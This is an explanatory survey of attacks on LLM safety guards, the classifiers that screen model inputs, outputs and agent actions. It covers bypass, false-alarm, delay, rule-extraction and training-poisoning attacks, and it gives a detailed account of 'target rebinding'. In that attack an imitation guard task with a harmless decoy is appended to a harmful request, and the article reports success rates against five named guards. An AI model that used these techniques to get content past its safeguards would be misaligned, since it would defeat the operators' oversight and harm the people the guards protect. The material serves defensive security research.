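# Attacks on LLM safety guards: how they differ from jailbreaks and why the research is at an early stage

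## What a safety guard is and where it sits

A safety guard is a program that checks the inputs or outputs of a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for violations of a safety policy. Developers also call it a guardrail, safeguard, moderation filter or safety classifier. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail broadly, as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. The protected model is the model whose inputs, outputs or actions the guard checks. If the guard judges that an item violates the policy, it flags the item and the application blocks it. Otherwise, the guard clears the item and the application passes it on.

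### Guards and trained refusals

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb usually does so because its developer rewarded such refusals during training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters that produce the model's other answers. A guard is a separate component with its own rules or parameters, and it can flag a message that the protected model would have answered. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Shield to Target* that training shapes how a model behaves in general, while a guard makes an explicit decision about a specific case during use. Large deployments tend to have both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes safety classifiers as a further layer around models that the company has already trained to respond safely.

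Two systems at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are borderline cases of safety guards. Since June 2026, Claude has produced a short safety assessment of a conversation right after answering, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On one model, Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier finds. They are a form of monitoring rather than a guard, because the protected model produces them itself and they go to later review without blocking anything. The other system is a linear probe, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses as the first stage of a guard. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word. The probe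 relies on the protected model for nearly all of its computation, but it counts as a guard because it has its own weights and gives its own verdict.

### The places where a guard can check

A guard can check the user's message before the protected model runs, or check the model's answer before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two different tasks, since users mostly ask for things and models mostly provide them. Checking only the user's message would miss the problem in the paper's example, where a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

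Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so Cunningham and colleagues built a guard that checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Chatbots display their answers word by word, so a guard that needs the complete answer gives its verdict after the user has read most of it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, one version of which avoids this delay by giving a verdict at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the answer is generated.

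Agents add two more places where a guard can sit. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to do things like open web pages, edit files and run code. Much of the text it reads comes from neither the user nor the developer, and a guard can check this text as it arrives. A guard can also check the agent's next action before the agent takes it. In the scheme Zhou and colleagues describe, the guard receives the user's task, what the agent has seen and done so far, and the proposed action. If the guard flags the action, the agent halts or makes a new plan. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are both coding agents, use guards of this kind to approve actions without asking a person each time.

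### Rules, classifiers and written analysis

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce content it was configured to refuse. It sorts the guards into three types by technique.

The simplest type of guard applies fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a table of which tools an agent may use. Rules are fast and predictable, but they can't take context into account. A list that contains "kill" will flag a question about killing a frozen computer process.

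A classifier learns from labelled examples and outputs a score or a label. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern for many that followed. Inan and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses to answer "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category of any violation. The probability that the model gives to that first word serves as the score. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024) describes Google's guard, which works in much the same way but answers "Yes" or "No" and checks one type of harm at a time. Qwen3Guard has three labels, adding "controversial" for content that is harmful only in some settings. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images that answers a yes/no question written by the developer.

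The third type is a language model that writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy in ordinary prose and the content to check, and the developer can read its reasoning to see how it reached its verdict. Each check takes longer than with Shieldstral, because the guard generates a passage of text instead of one token.

All five guards just named are language models. Classifiers and analysts differ mainly in whether they produce anything before the verdict.

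### One request, from message to verdict

Suppose someone types a question into a company's support chatbot, and the company uses Shieldstral. The application builds a prompt for the guard from three pieces: an instruction about how strict to be, a safety question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the user's message. The guard processes this once. The application then looks at only two of the numbers that come out, the raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the answers "yes" and "no", and turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

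$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 0, the score is about 0.88. The application compares it with a threshold, which Calvi and colleagues set at 0.5. Since 0.88 is higher, the guard flags the message, the user gets a stock refusal, and the protected model never runs. If the score were 0.27, the guard would clear the message. The protected model would then write an answer, which would go through the same steps with a question suited to answers.

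### What the threshold trades away

A guard can clear harmful content (missed harm, or a false negative) or flag harmless content (a false alarm, or a false positive). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

A hypothetical guard scores twenty messages and flags every message that scores at or above a threshold. The ten harmful messages score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66, 0.52, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.09. The ten harmless ones score 0.86, 0.61, 0.41, 0.33, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

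| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

One harmless message scores higher than seven of the harmful ones, so no threshold classifies all twenty messages correctly, and only a better guard could fix that.

Real traffic is also far less balanced than ten harmful messages and ten legitimate ones. If 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, this guard at a threshold of 0.5 stops about 70 of them and blocks nearly 20,000 legitimate messages. Developers of large services therefore often set the threshold according to how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early test systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. *Constitutional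 Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported that the preceding system added refusals in 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues listed that rate as one of the things that had limited the earlier system's use.

A developer can also reduce false alarms by using two guards in a row. In one version of the Anthropic system, a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and sends about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate one, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can use a low threshold because its false alarms take up some computing time but do not block anybody by themselves.

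Some guards offer the threshold as a setting. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a platform for businesses that lets administrators choose high, medium or low sensitivity. The better setting depends on the data. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both kinds of error. On another set, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

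Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, measured both error rates for five guards on common material, before attempting any attack:

| Guard and size (parameters) | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 72.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict), 0.6 billion | 10.7% | 27.8% |
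| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.5% | 12.0% |

With almost no exceptions, the fewer harmful items a guard misses, the more harmless ones it flags. The error rates look terrible, but one should be careful with them because the harmful items come from six datasets with different notions of harm, many of the harmless items were chosen because guards tend to flag them, and some of the guards are the smallest of their family. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 systems, left out borderline content, and there the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful requests with no false alarms. A detection rate means little by itself. In the same comparison, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak tests, many of which had a harmless request inside a jailbreak's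 wording.

### When no verdict comes

Sometimes a guard gives no verdict because it crashes, exceeds a time limit, or runs out of tokens halfway through an analysis. The developer has to decide beforehand how the system handles this. A fail-open system lets the content through unchecked, and users notice nothing. A fail-closed system blocks the content, which is safer, but a broken guard then makes the whole service unavailable. The choice matters most for guards that write long analyses and for agents, which cannot safely proceed until the verdict arrives.

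### What an attacker can see

How hard a guard is to attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker can read the guard's parameters and calculate how each change to a text would move the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. This access may be score-only, where the attacker sees the score, or label-only, where the attacker sees just the verdict. An attacker who sees the score can learn that a rewording lowered it from 0.93 to 0.71 even though the guard flagged both versions. Many users of a finished product see less than the verdict, because a refusal from the guard often looks the same as one from the protected model.

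The weights of all five guards in Kanwat's comparison are public, so anyone can get white-box access to a copy. That does not reveal which guard a given company runs, or what policy and threshold it uses.

### Why developers add guards, and why attackers care

Retraining a large model to change what it refuses is slow, and a company that rents its model from another firm usually cannot do it at all. A developer can change a guard without changing the model it protects. With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, this means editing a paragraph of policy or a question, so one guard can serve quite different products. Calvi and colleagues point out that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Older classifiers need retraining when the policy changes, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard says that a classifier trained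 on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform that guard.

Guards are also usually smaller than the models they protect. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of three available base models partly to keep running costs down. Waibl and colleagues found that specialised guards checked ordinary content about five times as fast as general-purpose LLMs, or about three times as fast when they compared only systems reached over the internet. Cost depended more on how the developer ran the system than on whether it was a specialised guard or a general-purpose LLM. Safety checks can still take a lot of computing power, and in some of its launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of the total on safety reasoning.

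A guard is worth attacking because it is small and because it processes text from strangers. A model of a few billion parameters has to judge text meant for a much more capable one. In the guards that Kanwat studied, that text enters the same stream of tokens as the instructions for judging it, and a language model cannot always tell the two apart. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers might be able to exploit this weakness in Llama Guard. When OpenAI tested the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard with user messages that tried to override its system instructions, it scored 0.512 out of 1, lower than the 0.639 of the general-purpose model it was built from.

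## How attacking the guard differs from jailbreaking the model

A jailbreak targets the protected model's trained refusals. A guard attack is any deliberate attempt to make the guard give a wrong verdict, fail to give one in time, reveal its rules or learn wrong ones. A single message can contain both. Some guard attacks help a jailbreak succeed, but others have nothing to do with harmful answers and instead hurt the service's ordinary users.

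### From the model's refusals to the guard

Early research on attacks focused almost entirely on the model. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups handwritten jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe, for example through role-play. Others put the request into a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model can read but its safety training did not cover. Researchers also automated the search for jailbreaks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from 2023, uses white-box access to a model to find a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to comply. PAP, from 2024, uses another language model to reword the request with persuasion techniques.

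Neither GCG nor PAP takes a guard into account, and a guard stops much of what they produce. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) tried both on Guanaco-13B, a chat model, with and without a second language model checking its answers. With Vicuna-33B as the guard, GCG's success rate fell from 88% to 14%, and PAP's from 84% to 33%. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) suggest that PAP, which uses persuasion, does comparatively well against guards because many harmful requests also have legitimate uses. A persuasive version of such a request can look benign and draw an answer that reads like responsible advice. When they used only requests with no innocent reading, PAP's success rate against their two best guards dropped to zero.

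*PRP*, which appeared in February 2024, defined the problem of attacking a model and its guard together. Write $M(p)$ for the protected model's answer to a prompt $p$, and $G$ for the guard's verdict on that answer, with 1 for flag and 0 for clear. The guarded system $S$ then behaves as follows:

$$S(p)=\begin{cases} M(p) & \text{if } G(M(p))=0\\ \text{a stock refusal} & \text{if } G(M(p))=1\end{cases}$$

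The attacker starts with a prompt $p_0$ that already jailbreaks the model, but the guard flags the answer, so the attacker sees only the refusal. The problem is to find an altered prompt $p'$ for which

$$S(p')=M(p_0)$$

Under this definition, an attack must make the system return the answer that the guard was blocking. It assumes that a jailbreak of the model already works and treats the guard as a second obstacle to the same answer.

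A search like GCG relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would move a score. It cannot trace gradients from the guard's score back to the model's input, because the guard reads the finished answer, which the model writes by picking one token after another, and gradients do not pass through those picks. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. They searched for a short text that makes the guard approve any answer beginning with it, and separately got the protected model to begin its answers with that text.

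The study considered attackers with white-box access to the guard, with black-box access to its scores, and with no access at all. An attacker without access prepares the text on a surrogate, a model run locally as a stand-in for the guard. Text prepared this way often worked on the real guard too. When GPT-3.5 guarded Vicuna-33B, the PAP jailbreak alone succeeded 12% of the time. Adding text prepared on surrogates raised this to 88%, the same rate as with no guard. The criterion for success was lenient, because any answer that got past the guard and contained no stock refusal phrase counted, even if it was useless.

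The attack also has a practical weakness. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a second guard that checks the user's message could block the odd-looking prompt. They built systems with guards on both sides of the model Qwen3-14B and attacked the components one at a time. Against their strongest system, this staged attack got harmful answers to 71% of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, while PAP got none. They used a stricter standard than *PRP*, counting only answers that a judge model gave the top harmfulness score. The guards also had an advantage that few products could give them, because the researchers set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests.

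In both studies, the attacker still wants a harmful answer. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (April 2025), Zhang, Xiong and Mao reversed this goal by making safeguards reject harmless requests, which they describe as fundamentally different from jailbreaking. Zhou and colleagues' attack on agent guards targets the time a guard takes to reach a verdict, and can succeed even when the verdict is right.

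### Five aims

These studies and the older security literature suggest five reasons someone might attack a guard. The table describes a typical attacker for each.

| Aim | Victim | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can observe | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The operator, and whoever the harmful answer or action hurts | The content under review: their own message, or a page or tool result that the system reads | Anything from the guard's parameters to nothing but the final response | The guard clears harmful content that it would otherwise flag |
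| False alarms | Legitimate users | Text that ends up inside other people's requests | The parameters of a public guard, or only the refusals | The guard flags harmless requests |
| Exhausted computing time | Users waiting for the system, and the operator paying for it | Text in a page, file or message that an agent later reads | Everything on a surrogate; on the target, only delays, timeouts and whether the action goes ahead | A verdict takes far more computation than normal, whatever the verdict is |
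| Learning the guard's identity or rules | The operator, and later anyone hurt by an attack that uses the knowledge | Their own queries | Verdicts, the wording of refusals, response times | The attacker can name the guard or predict its verdicts |
| Corrupted training | The operator and its users | Some of the examples the guard learns from, and sometimes a trigger phrase in later requests | Often only how the finished guard behaves | The guard learns to make errors that the attacker wants |

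The amount an attacker can observe varies widely within each row. McKenzie and colleagues found that even closed systems revealed more than necessary. Claude Opus 4's programming interface showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer the same for GPT-5 from indirect clues across several queries. This is a small part of what the fourth row covers, but an attacker can use it to decide whether to change the part of the message meant for the guard or the part meant for the model.

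A backdoor is a form of corrupted training in which the guard behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. It requires more from the attacker than the other attacks, because they must tamper with the training data and also get the trigger into later requests. Zhang and colleagues cover four scenarios, which are backdoors, ordinary poisoned training data, and two kinds of attack on a finished system. They use "safeguard" for both trained refusals and separate guards, so part of their evidence concerns the protected model rather than a guard.

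### Users and third parties

The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the system's primary user attacks it through the queries they send. It lists a different capability, resource control, for attackers who change the documents or web pages that a system reads while it runs.

Attacks on guards can come from users or third parties. The attacker in Kanwat's study controls only the content that the guard judges, which could be a user's message, a passage that the application has looked up, or the result of an agent's tool call. The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study is always a third party, who publishes a web page, adds a file to a public code repository, or sends a message that enters an agent's workflow. This attacker cannot choose the user's task or force the agent to visit the page.

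In a false-alarm attack, the attacker almost has to be someone other than the victim, because a user who gets the guard to flag their own message blocks only themselves. To block others, the attacker needs to get text into their requests, and Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Many applications wrap the user's input in a saved prompt template. An attacker could change the template through a software vulnerability, or pose as a helpful source of templates and wait for people to adopt one.

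The victim may open the template and read it, so the planted text should be short and should not look like a harmful request. A jailbreaker typing into their own chat window does not have to hide the text from another user, though the company running the service may be watching.

### What each attack needs in order to succeed

Suppose a system has a guard on each side of the model. An attacker wants an answer to a harmful request $q$ and sends an altered version $q'$. Let $H(q,r)$ be 1 if the response $r$ is a harmful answer to $q$. In a simplified form of McKenzie and colleagues' definition, the jailbreak succeeds only if three conditions hold together:

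$$G_{\text{in}}(q')=0,\qquad G_{\text{out}}(M(q'))=0,\qquad H(q,M(q'))=1$$

The last condition compares the answer with the original request $q$, because the attacker gains nothing if the altered message gets past both guards but the model writes about something else.

A false-alarm attack has a much shorter list. Zhang and colleagues treat each request as a user's text $u$ joined to a template $t$, which the attacker replaces with $t'$. The aim is that for every harmless text $u$ in some large set,

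$$G(u\oplus t)=0\quad\text{and}\quad G(u\oplus t')=1$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two texts together. The guard used to clear the request and now flags it. Neither $M$ nor $H$ appears, because the attack is complete once the guard has given its verdict. If the attacker corrupts the guard's training instead, the template can stay as it was, and $G$ changes into a different guard $G'$ that flags the same harmless requests.

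In a delay attack, the verdict drops out as well. Let $C(x)$ be the computation that the guard spends on the context $x$, and let $x'$ be the same context with the attacker's text in it. The attack succeeds if

$$\frac{C(x')}{C(x)}\geq\rho$$

for some factor $\rho$ large enough to cause trouble. Zhou and colleagues use the length of the guard's written analysis as their main measure of $C$.

The false-alarm condition is easier to meet in that it involves one component instead of three, but harder in that it has to hold for texts the attacker has never seen. A jailbreaker can send many versions of a request and keep the one that works. McKenzie and colleagues allowed 40 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any got through. If a false-alarm attack works on only some requests, the victim can often rephrase and carry on, so the attacker needs text that works on nearly anything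 the victim might type.

### A bypass rate is not a harm rate

Many studies of missed harm report a bypass rate. They take the harmful items that a guard flags when there is no attack and measure the share that it clears under attack. This rate measures only the guard's performance, and it can differ greatly from the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a system that has a guard on the input. The guard flags 800 of them, and the model refuses 95% of the other 200, so the system gives 10 harmful answers. If an attacker makes the guard clear 90% of the requests it used to flag, another 720 reach the model. The model still answers 5% of the 920 requests it now receives, so the system gives 46 harmful answers.

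| | No attack | Guard attack | No guard at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the guard flags | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Requests that reach the model | 200 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Requests the model refuses | 190 | 874 | 950 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 46 | 50 |

Although the bypass rate is 90%, only 4.6% of the harmful requests get a harmful answer, which is still more than four times as many as before the attack. The last column shows that there would be 50 harmful answers without any guard. The guard prevented 40 of them before the attack and prevents only 4 during it. The attack therefore removes 90% of the guard's protection, which matches the bypass rate.

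How many harmful answers this means in practice depends on the model. For $N$ harmful requests, of which the guard normally flags $F$, with a bypass rate $b$ and a model that answers a share $a$ of what it receives,

$$\text{harmful answers}=a\,(N-F+bF)$$

If the model refused only 40% of harmful requests instead of 95%, the same attack would raise the number of harmful answers from 120 to 552.

Mangaokar and colleagues tested cases near both extremes. GCG strings prepared on other models had a 0% success rate against Llama2-70B, even without a guard. Defeating the guard as well brought the rate to only 1% or 2%. Mistral-7B, which they class as unaligned, answered 99% of harmful prompts without a guard. With Llama2-70B as its guard, the system answered 8%, and a white-box attack on the guard brought that back to 98%. When a model refuses almost nothing, the bypass rate and the harm rate are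 nearly equal.

The formula assumes that the model refuses the same share of requests whether or not they contain text meant for the guard. In real attacks, that text can make the model more or less likely to comply. Against a model with no guard, McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack was less effective than plain PAP because the extra text sometimes distracted the model from the question. In *PRP* the extra text sometimes helped. PAP succeeded on 66% of prompts against an unguarded Llama2-70B, while the combined attack succeeded on 74% to 76% with a guard in place. Mangaokar and colleagues attribute this to the sample questions and answers in their prompts, which may have made the model more likely to comply. The formula also doesn't account for overlap between the requests the guard flags and those the model refuses. The requests a guard flags are probably more blatant than the ones it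 misses, and the model may refuse more of them too. In that case 46 would be an overestimate.

Kanwat measures success at the guard and says that the bypass rate is an upper bound on end-to-end harm. In the example, no more than 720 of the 800 flagged requests could lead to harmful answers, however weak the model was. The bound does not cover the 200 requests that the guard missed from the start, and for some guards that group is large. ShieldGemma missed 72% of Kanwat's harmful items, so even a bypass rate of 100% would add only the other 28% to what gets past it.

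### Is a guard attack just one step of a jailbreak?

One could reasonably object that attacks on the guard don't need to be treated as a separate subject, because the guard is just one in a series of obstacles and an attacker has to get past all of them.

This is mostly right for missed harm. *PRP* defines success as getting the model's harmful answer, and McKenzie and colleagues treat the guards as stages in a single attack. Text aimed at one component also interferes with another, which is a good reason to test whole systems. A company that wants to know how easily people can get dangerous instructions from its chatbot needs more than the guard's bypass rate.

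Even with missed harm, however, the attacker sometimes has no model refusal left to defeat. The model may have little safety training, like Mistral-7B in the example above. Or the guard may be checking an action that an agent has already decided to take, which can run as soon as the guard clears it. Kanwat's target rebinding also differs from most jailbreaks because it doesn't rely on persuasion. It gets the guard to judge a harmless sentence supplied by the attacker instead of the real request.

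The objection fails for false alarms, where the attacker wants the guard to flag a request, while a jailbreaker needs the guard to let it through. If an attacker gets the guard to flag 900 of 1,000 harmless requests, the service rejects those 900 regardless of how the protected model would have responded. Training the model to refuse more reliably would reduce the 46 harmful answers in the earlier example, but it would not help any of the blocked users get an answer. Lowering the guard's threshold to catch more jailbreaks also makes false alarms easier to cause.

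Delay attacks also succeed without the model giving a harmful answer, although a guard that times out in a fail-open system can let a jailbreak through.

Learning about the guard and corrupting its training can both help with a later jailbreak, but these attacks are complete before anyone asks the model for anything harmful, and they can serve other purposes. McKenzie and colleagues had a 71% success rate when they could tell which component had blocked each attempt, and 33% when they could not and had to transfer text prepared on a surrogate system. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the value of that information alone, but it is evidence that such knowledge helps. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to cause false alarms, and a competitor who wanted to copy a company's moderation rules would need only the copy. Someone who corrupts a guard's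 training can likewise choose whether it learns to miss harmful content or to flag harmless content.

### Integrity and availability

Security researchers drew most of these distinctions long before LLMs existed. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) studied systems that learn to recognise spam or hostile network traffic. They use "attack" only for attempts against the learning system, and "intrusion" for attempts against the computers behind it. An attack on an intrusion detector may or may not allow an intrusion. An attack might, for example, make the learning system learn the wrong thing, deny service or reveal information about its internal state, and these examples cover three of the five aims in the table.

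The other two aims are to attack integrity and to attack availability. An integrity attack gets hostile input classified as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack, in the 2006 definition, causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied availability more closely to false positives. Its example is a dishonest merchant who wants a security system to mistake the customers of a rival's web store for intruders, and who has no interest in breaking into the store.

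Barreno and colleagues also distinguish attacks that influence the training data (causative) from those that only send inputs to a finished system (exploratory). Making a guard clear a harmful request is an exploratory attack on integrity, and planting text that gets harmless requests blocked is an exploratory attack on availability. Corrupting a guard's training is a causative attack and can target either integrity or availability.

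Delay is harder to classify, because a slow guard can make a service unusable without misclassifying anything. Copying a guard's rules falls under privacy in NIST's taxonomy, a category separate from integrity and availability that includes the confidentiality of the model itself. NIST also has a category for misuse, in which an attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on a system. This covers both jailbreaks and a user's attempt to get a harmful request past a guard. Causing false alarms or delays still counts as an attack on availability.

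In their 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues found few attacks on the availability of learning systems that did not involve the training data. They suspected that an attacker who could not influence training would usually have easier ways to deny service. But they did foresee that an attacker could send a flood of emails with pictures to delay other messages, because spam filters that analyse images take much longer than filters that read text.

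Guards that write out an analysis have made that possibility far more practical, since the text under review affects how much the guard writes. The old objection that an attacker who can edit files on a victim's computer could simply break the program still partly applies to false-alarm attacks, though Zhang and colleagues reply that blocking requests through the guard is harder to notice. The objection applies less to an attacker who plants text on a public web page, because that attacker has no access to the victim's machine and the guard may be the easiest part of the system to disrupt from outside.

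## Making the guard clear harmful text

An attacker can get a guard to clear harmful text by disguising the text, or by leaving it unchanged and interfering with how the guard reads it. Disguise is the older approach. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered characters and replaced words in attack prompts, and some of these changes got every prompt past a detector that normally caught most of them. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' security research lab, Unit 42, found that short pieces of ordinary formatting could change a language model's decision from block to allow, with a 99% success rate. The research paper on the tool used in that report, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), is less alarming. It tested models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, not safety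 guards, and the formatting worked much less well when added to a wrong answer than when submitted in place of one.

Kanwat's October 2026 study takes the other approach. The attacker keeps the harmful request word for word and only adds text around it, so the protected model can still read the request and act on it.

### A second task inside the content

Shieldstral's prompt has three parts, separated only by plain-text labels: the instruction, the safety question and the content field. The application pastes the user's message, the web page or the tool result into the content field. The guard processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens.

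The content can contain labels of its own. Suppose the developer asks the guard whether a text promotes violence. An attacker sends a harmful request followed by an imitation of the guard's task, with its own safety question and a sentence about watering tomatoes as the text to judge. The guard's input now contains two complete tasks, and the format does not show which one the developer wrote. If the guard answers the last one, it correctly judges the sentence about tomatoes harmless. The application then treats the whole message as harmless and passes on the harmful request.

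Kanwat calls this target rebinding and the harmless text the decoy. Shieldstral gave one harmful request a score of 0.999 when the request appeared alone and 0.023 when an imitation task followed it. The attacker never sees a score in this part of the study.

Target rebinding differs from the better-known problem of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed inside the content. Developers often respond to prompt injection by telling the model to ignore any such instructions. A rebinding attack doesn't need to contain an instruction, so there may be nothing for the guard to ignore. When Kanwat added a similar warning to Shieldstral's policy, the bypass rate stayed the same. Escaping the labels or fencing off the content, which Kanwat had expected to solve the problem, still left a bypass rate of 88% to 93%.

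### Persuasion, position or the wrong text

A guard might instead clear the attacked message because it is following an order, because the extra length makes it less accurate, or because it gives most weight to the text that comes last. To tell these explanations apart, Kanwat wrote down the predictions and the procedure before running the main experiment, and later published the outcome of every prediction, including four that the data refuted.

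The experiment used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Shieldstral scored 75 of them above 0.9 when there was no attack. Kanwat then added different kinds of text after each of the 75:

| Text added after the request | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard what came before | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| An imitation content field with the decoy, but no question | 9% |
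| An imitation question and content field | 100% |
| The same imitation task with the instruction in front of it | 92% |

The filler is about as long as the attack and comes last too, so neither length nor position is enough to explain the result. Persuasion doesn't explain it either. The guard cleared nothing when given the instruction alone, and the instruction made the full attack slightly less effective. If the guard were obeying the instruction, adding it should have helped the attack. Kanwat also tried forged verdicts, which claim that an earlier check found the content safe. In a separate test on 200 harmful items, the guard cleared 6% to 19% of them with forged verdicts and 96% with the imitation task.

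Position still matters a lot, since the same imitation task got only 15% of the requests cleared when Kanwat put it before each request instead of after.

If the guard judges the decoy, its verdict should depend on how harmful the decoy is. Kanwat tested this by combining 150 flagged requests with 40 decoys, which ranged from harmless to clearly harmful when Shieldstral scored them alone. The guard cleared the message 98% of the time with decoys that scored below 0.1, and never with decoys that scored above 0.9. The rank correlation between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a more harmful decoy always gave a lower bypass rate. If the extra structure alone had caused the bypass, the guard would have cleared the message regardless of the decoy's content.

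Kanwat counts this prediction as only partly supported. It required a correlation of −0.8 or stronger and a bypass rate that never rose from one band of decoy scores to the next. The estimated correlation met the first condition, but its 95% interval runs from −0.93 to −0.67, and a second set of items gave −0.78. The bypass rate failed the second condition because it rose between some bands. In a smaller test with 39 requests, the guard cleared only 33% of them when they were combined with a decoy that scored 0.03 by itself, and the attacked messages had a median score of 0.71. A guard that judged only the decoy would have scored all of those messages at about 0.03. The original request evidently still has some influence, so "the guard judges the last task" is a good but incomplete description of what Shieldstral does.

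Almost all the evidence is also behavioural. Kanwat tried to find the cause inside the model with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to see which ones change the verdict. This showed where the model reads out its verdict, but not how it picks the text to judge.

An attacker does not need to know the developer's exact question. Paraphrases of it worked every time, a generic safety question worked on 89% of requests, and an unrelated question worked on 9%. Mistral's training method may contribute to this. According to *Shieldstral*, Mistral varied the wording of questions and instructions during training so that the guard could handle whatever phrasing a customer chose. A guard trained to accept any reasonable phrasing will probably accept an attacker's too.

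### Results on five guards

Kanwat's benchmark, GuardRebind, runs 52 types of attack against the five guards whose error rates appeared earlier. The types differ, for example, in the style and language of the imitation labels, the number of imitation tasks and the harmfulness of the decoy. The benchmark tests each guard on 600 harmful items, except gpt-oss-safeguard, which it tests on 200.

| Guard | Items flagged without attack | Best of the 52 types | Imitation of the guard's own format | Instructions only | Best attack with a harmful decoy |
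|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 300 of 600 | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 113 of 200 | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 374 of 600 | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 168 of 600 | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 536 of 600 | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |

The "best" column somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because Kanwat chose the strongest attack for each guard after seeing the results. The column beside it is fairer, because Kanwat chose that attack before running the test items. Shieldstral's figure in that column is 72%, lower than the 100% in the first experiment, which used one decoy and requests from one source.

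Target rebinding explains the results on Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard best. The gpt-oss-safeguard result is a little surprising because the model already has the protections one would have recommended as a fix. Its policy sits in a separate system message that the content cannot enter, and OpenAI trained the model to prioritize such messages. In a test with 30 requests, imitating the model's format still got 93% of them cleared when the decoy was harmless, but none when the decoy was harmful.

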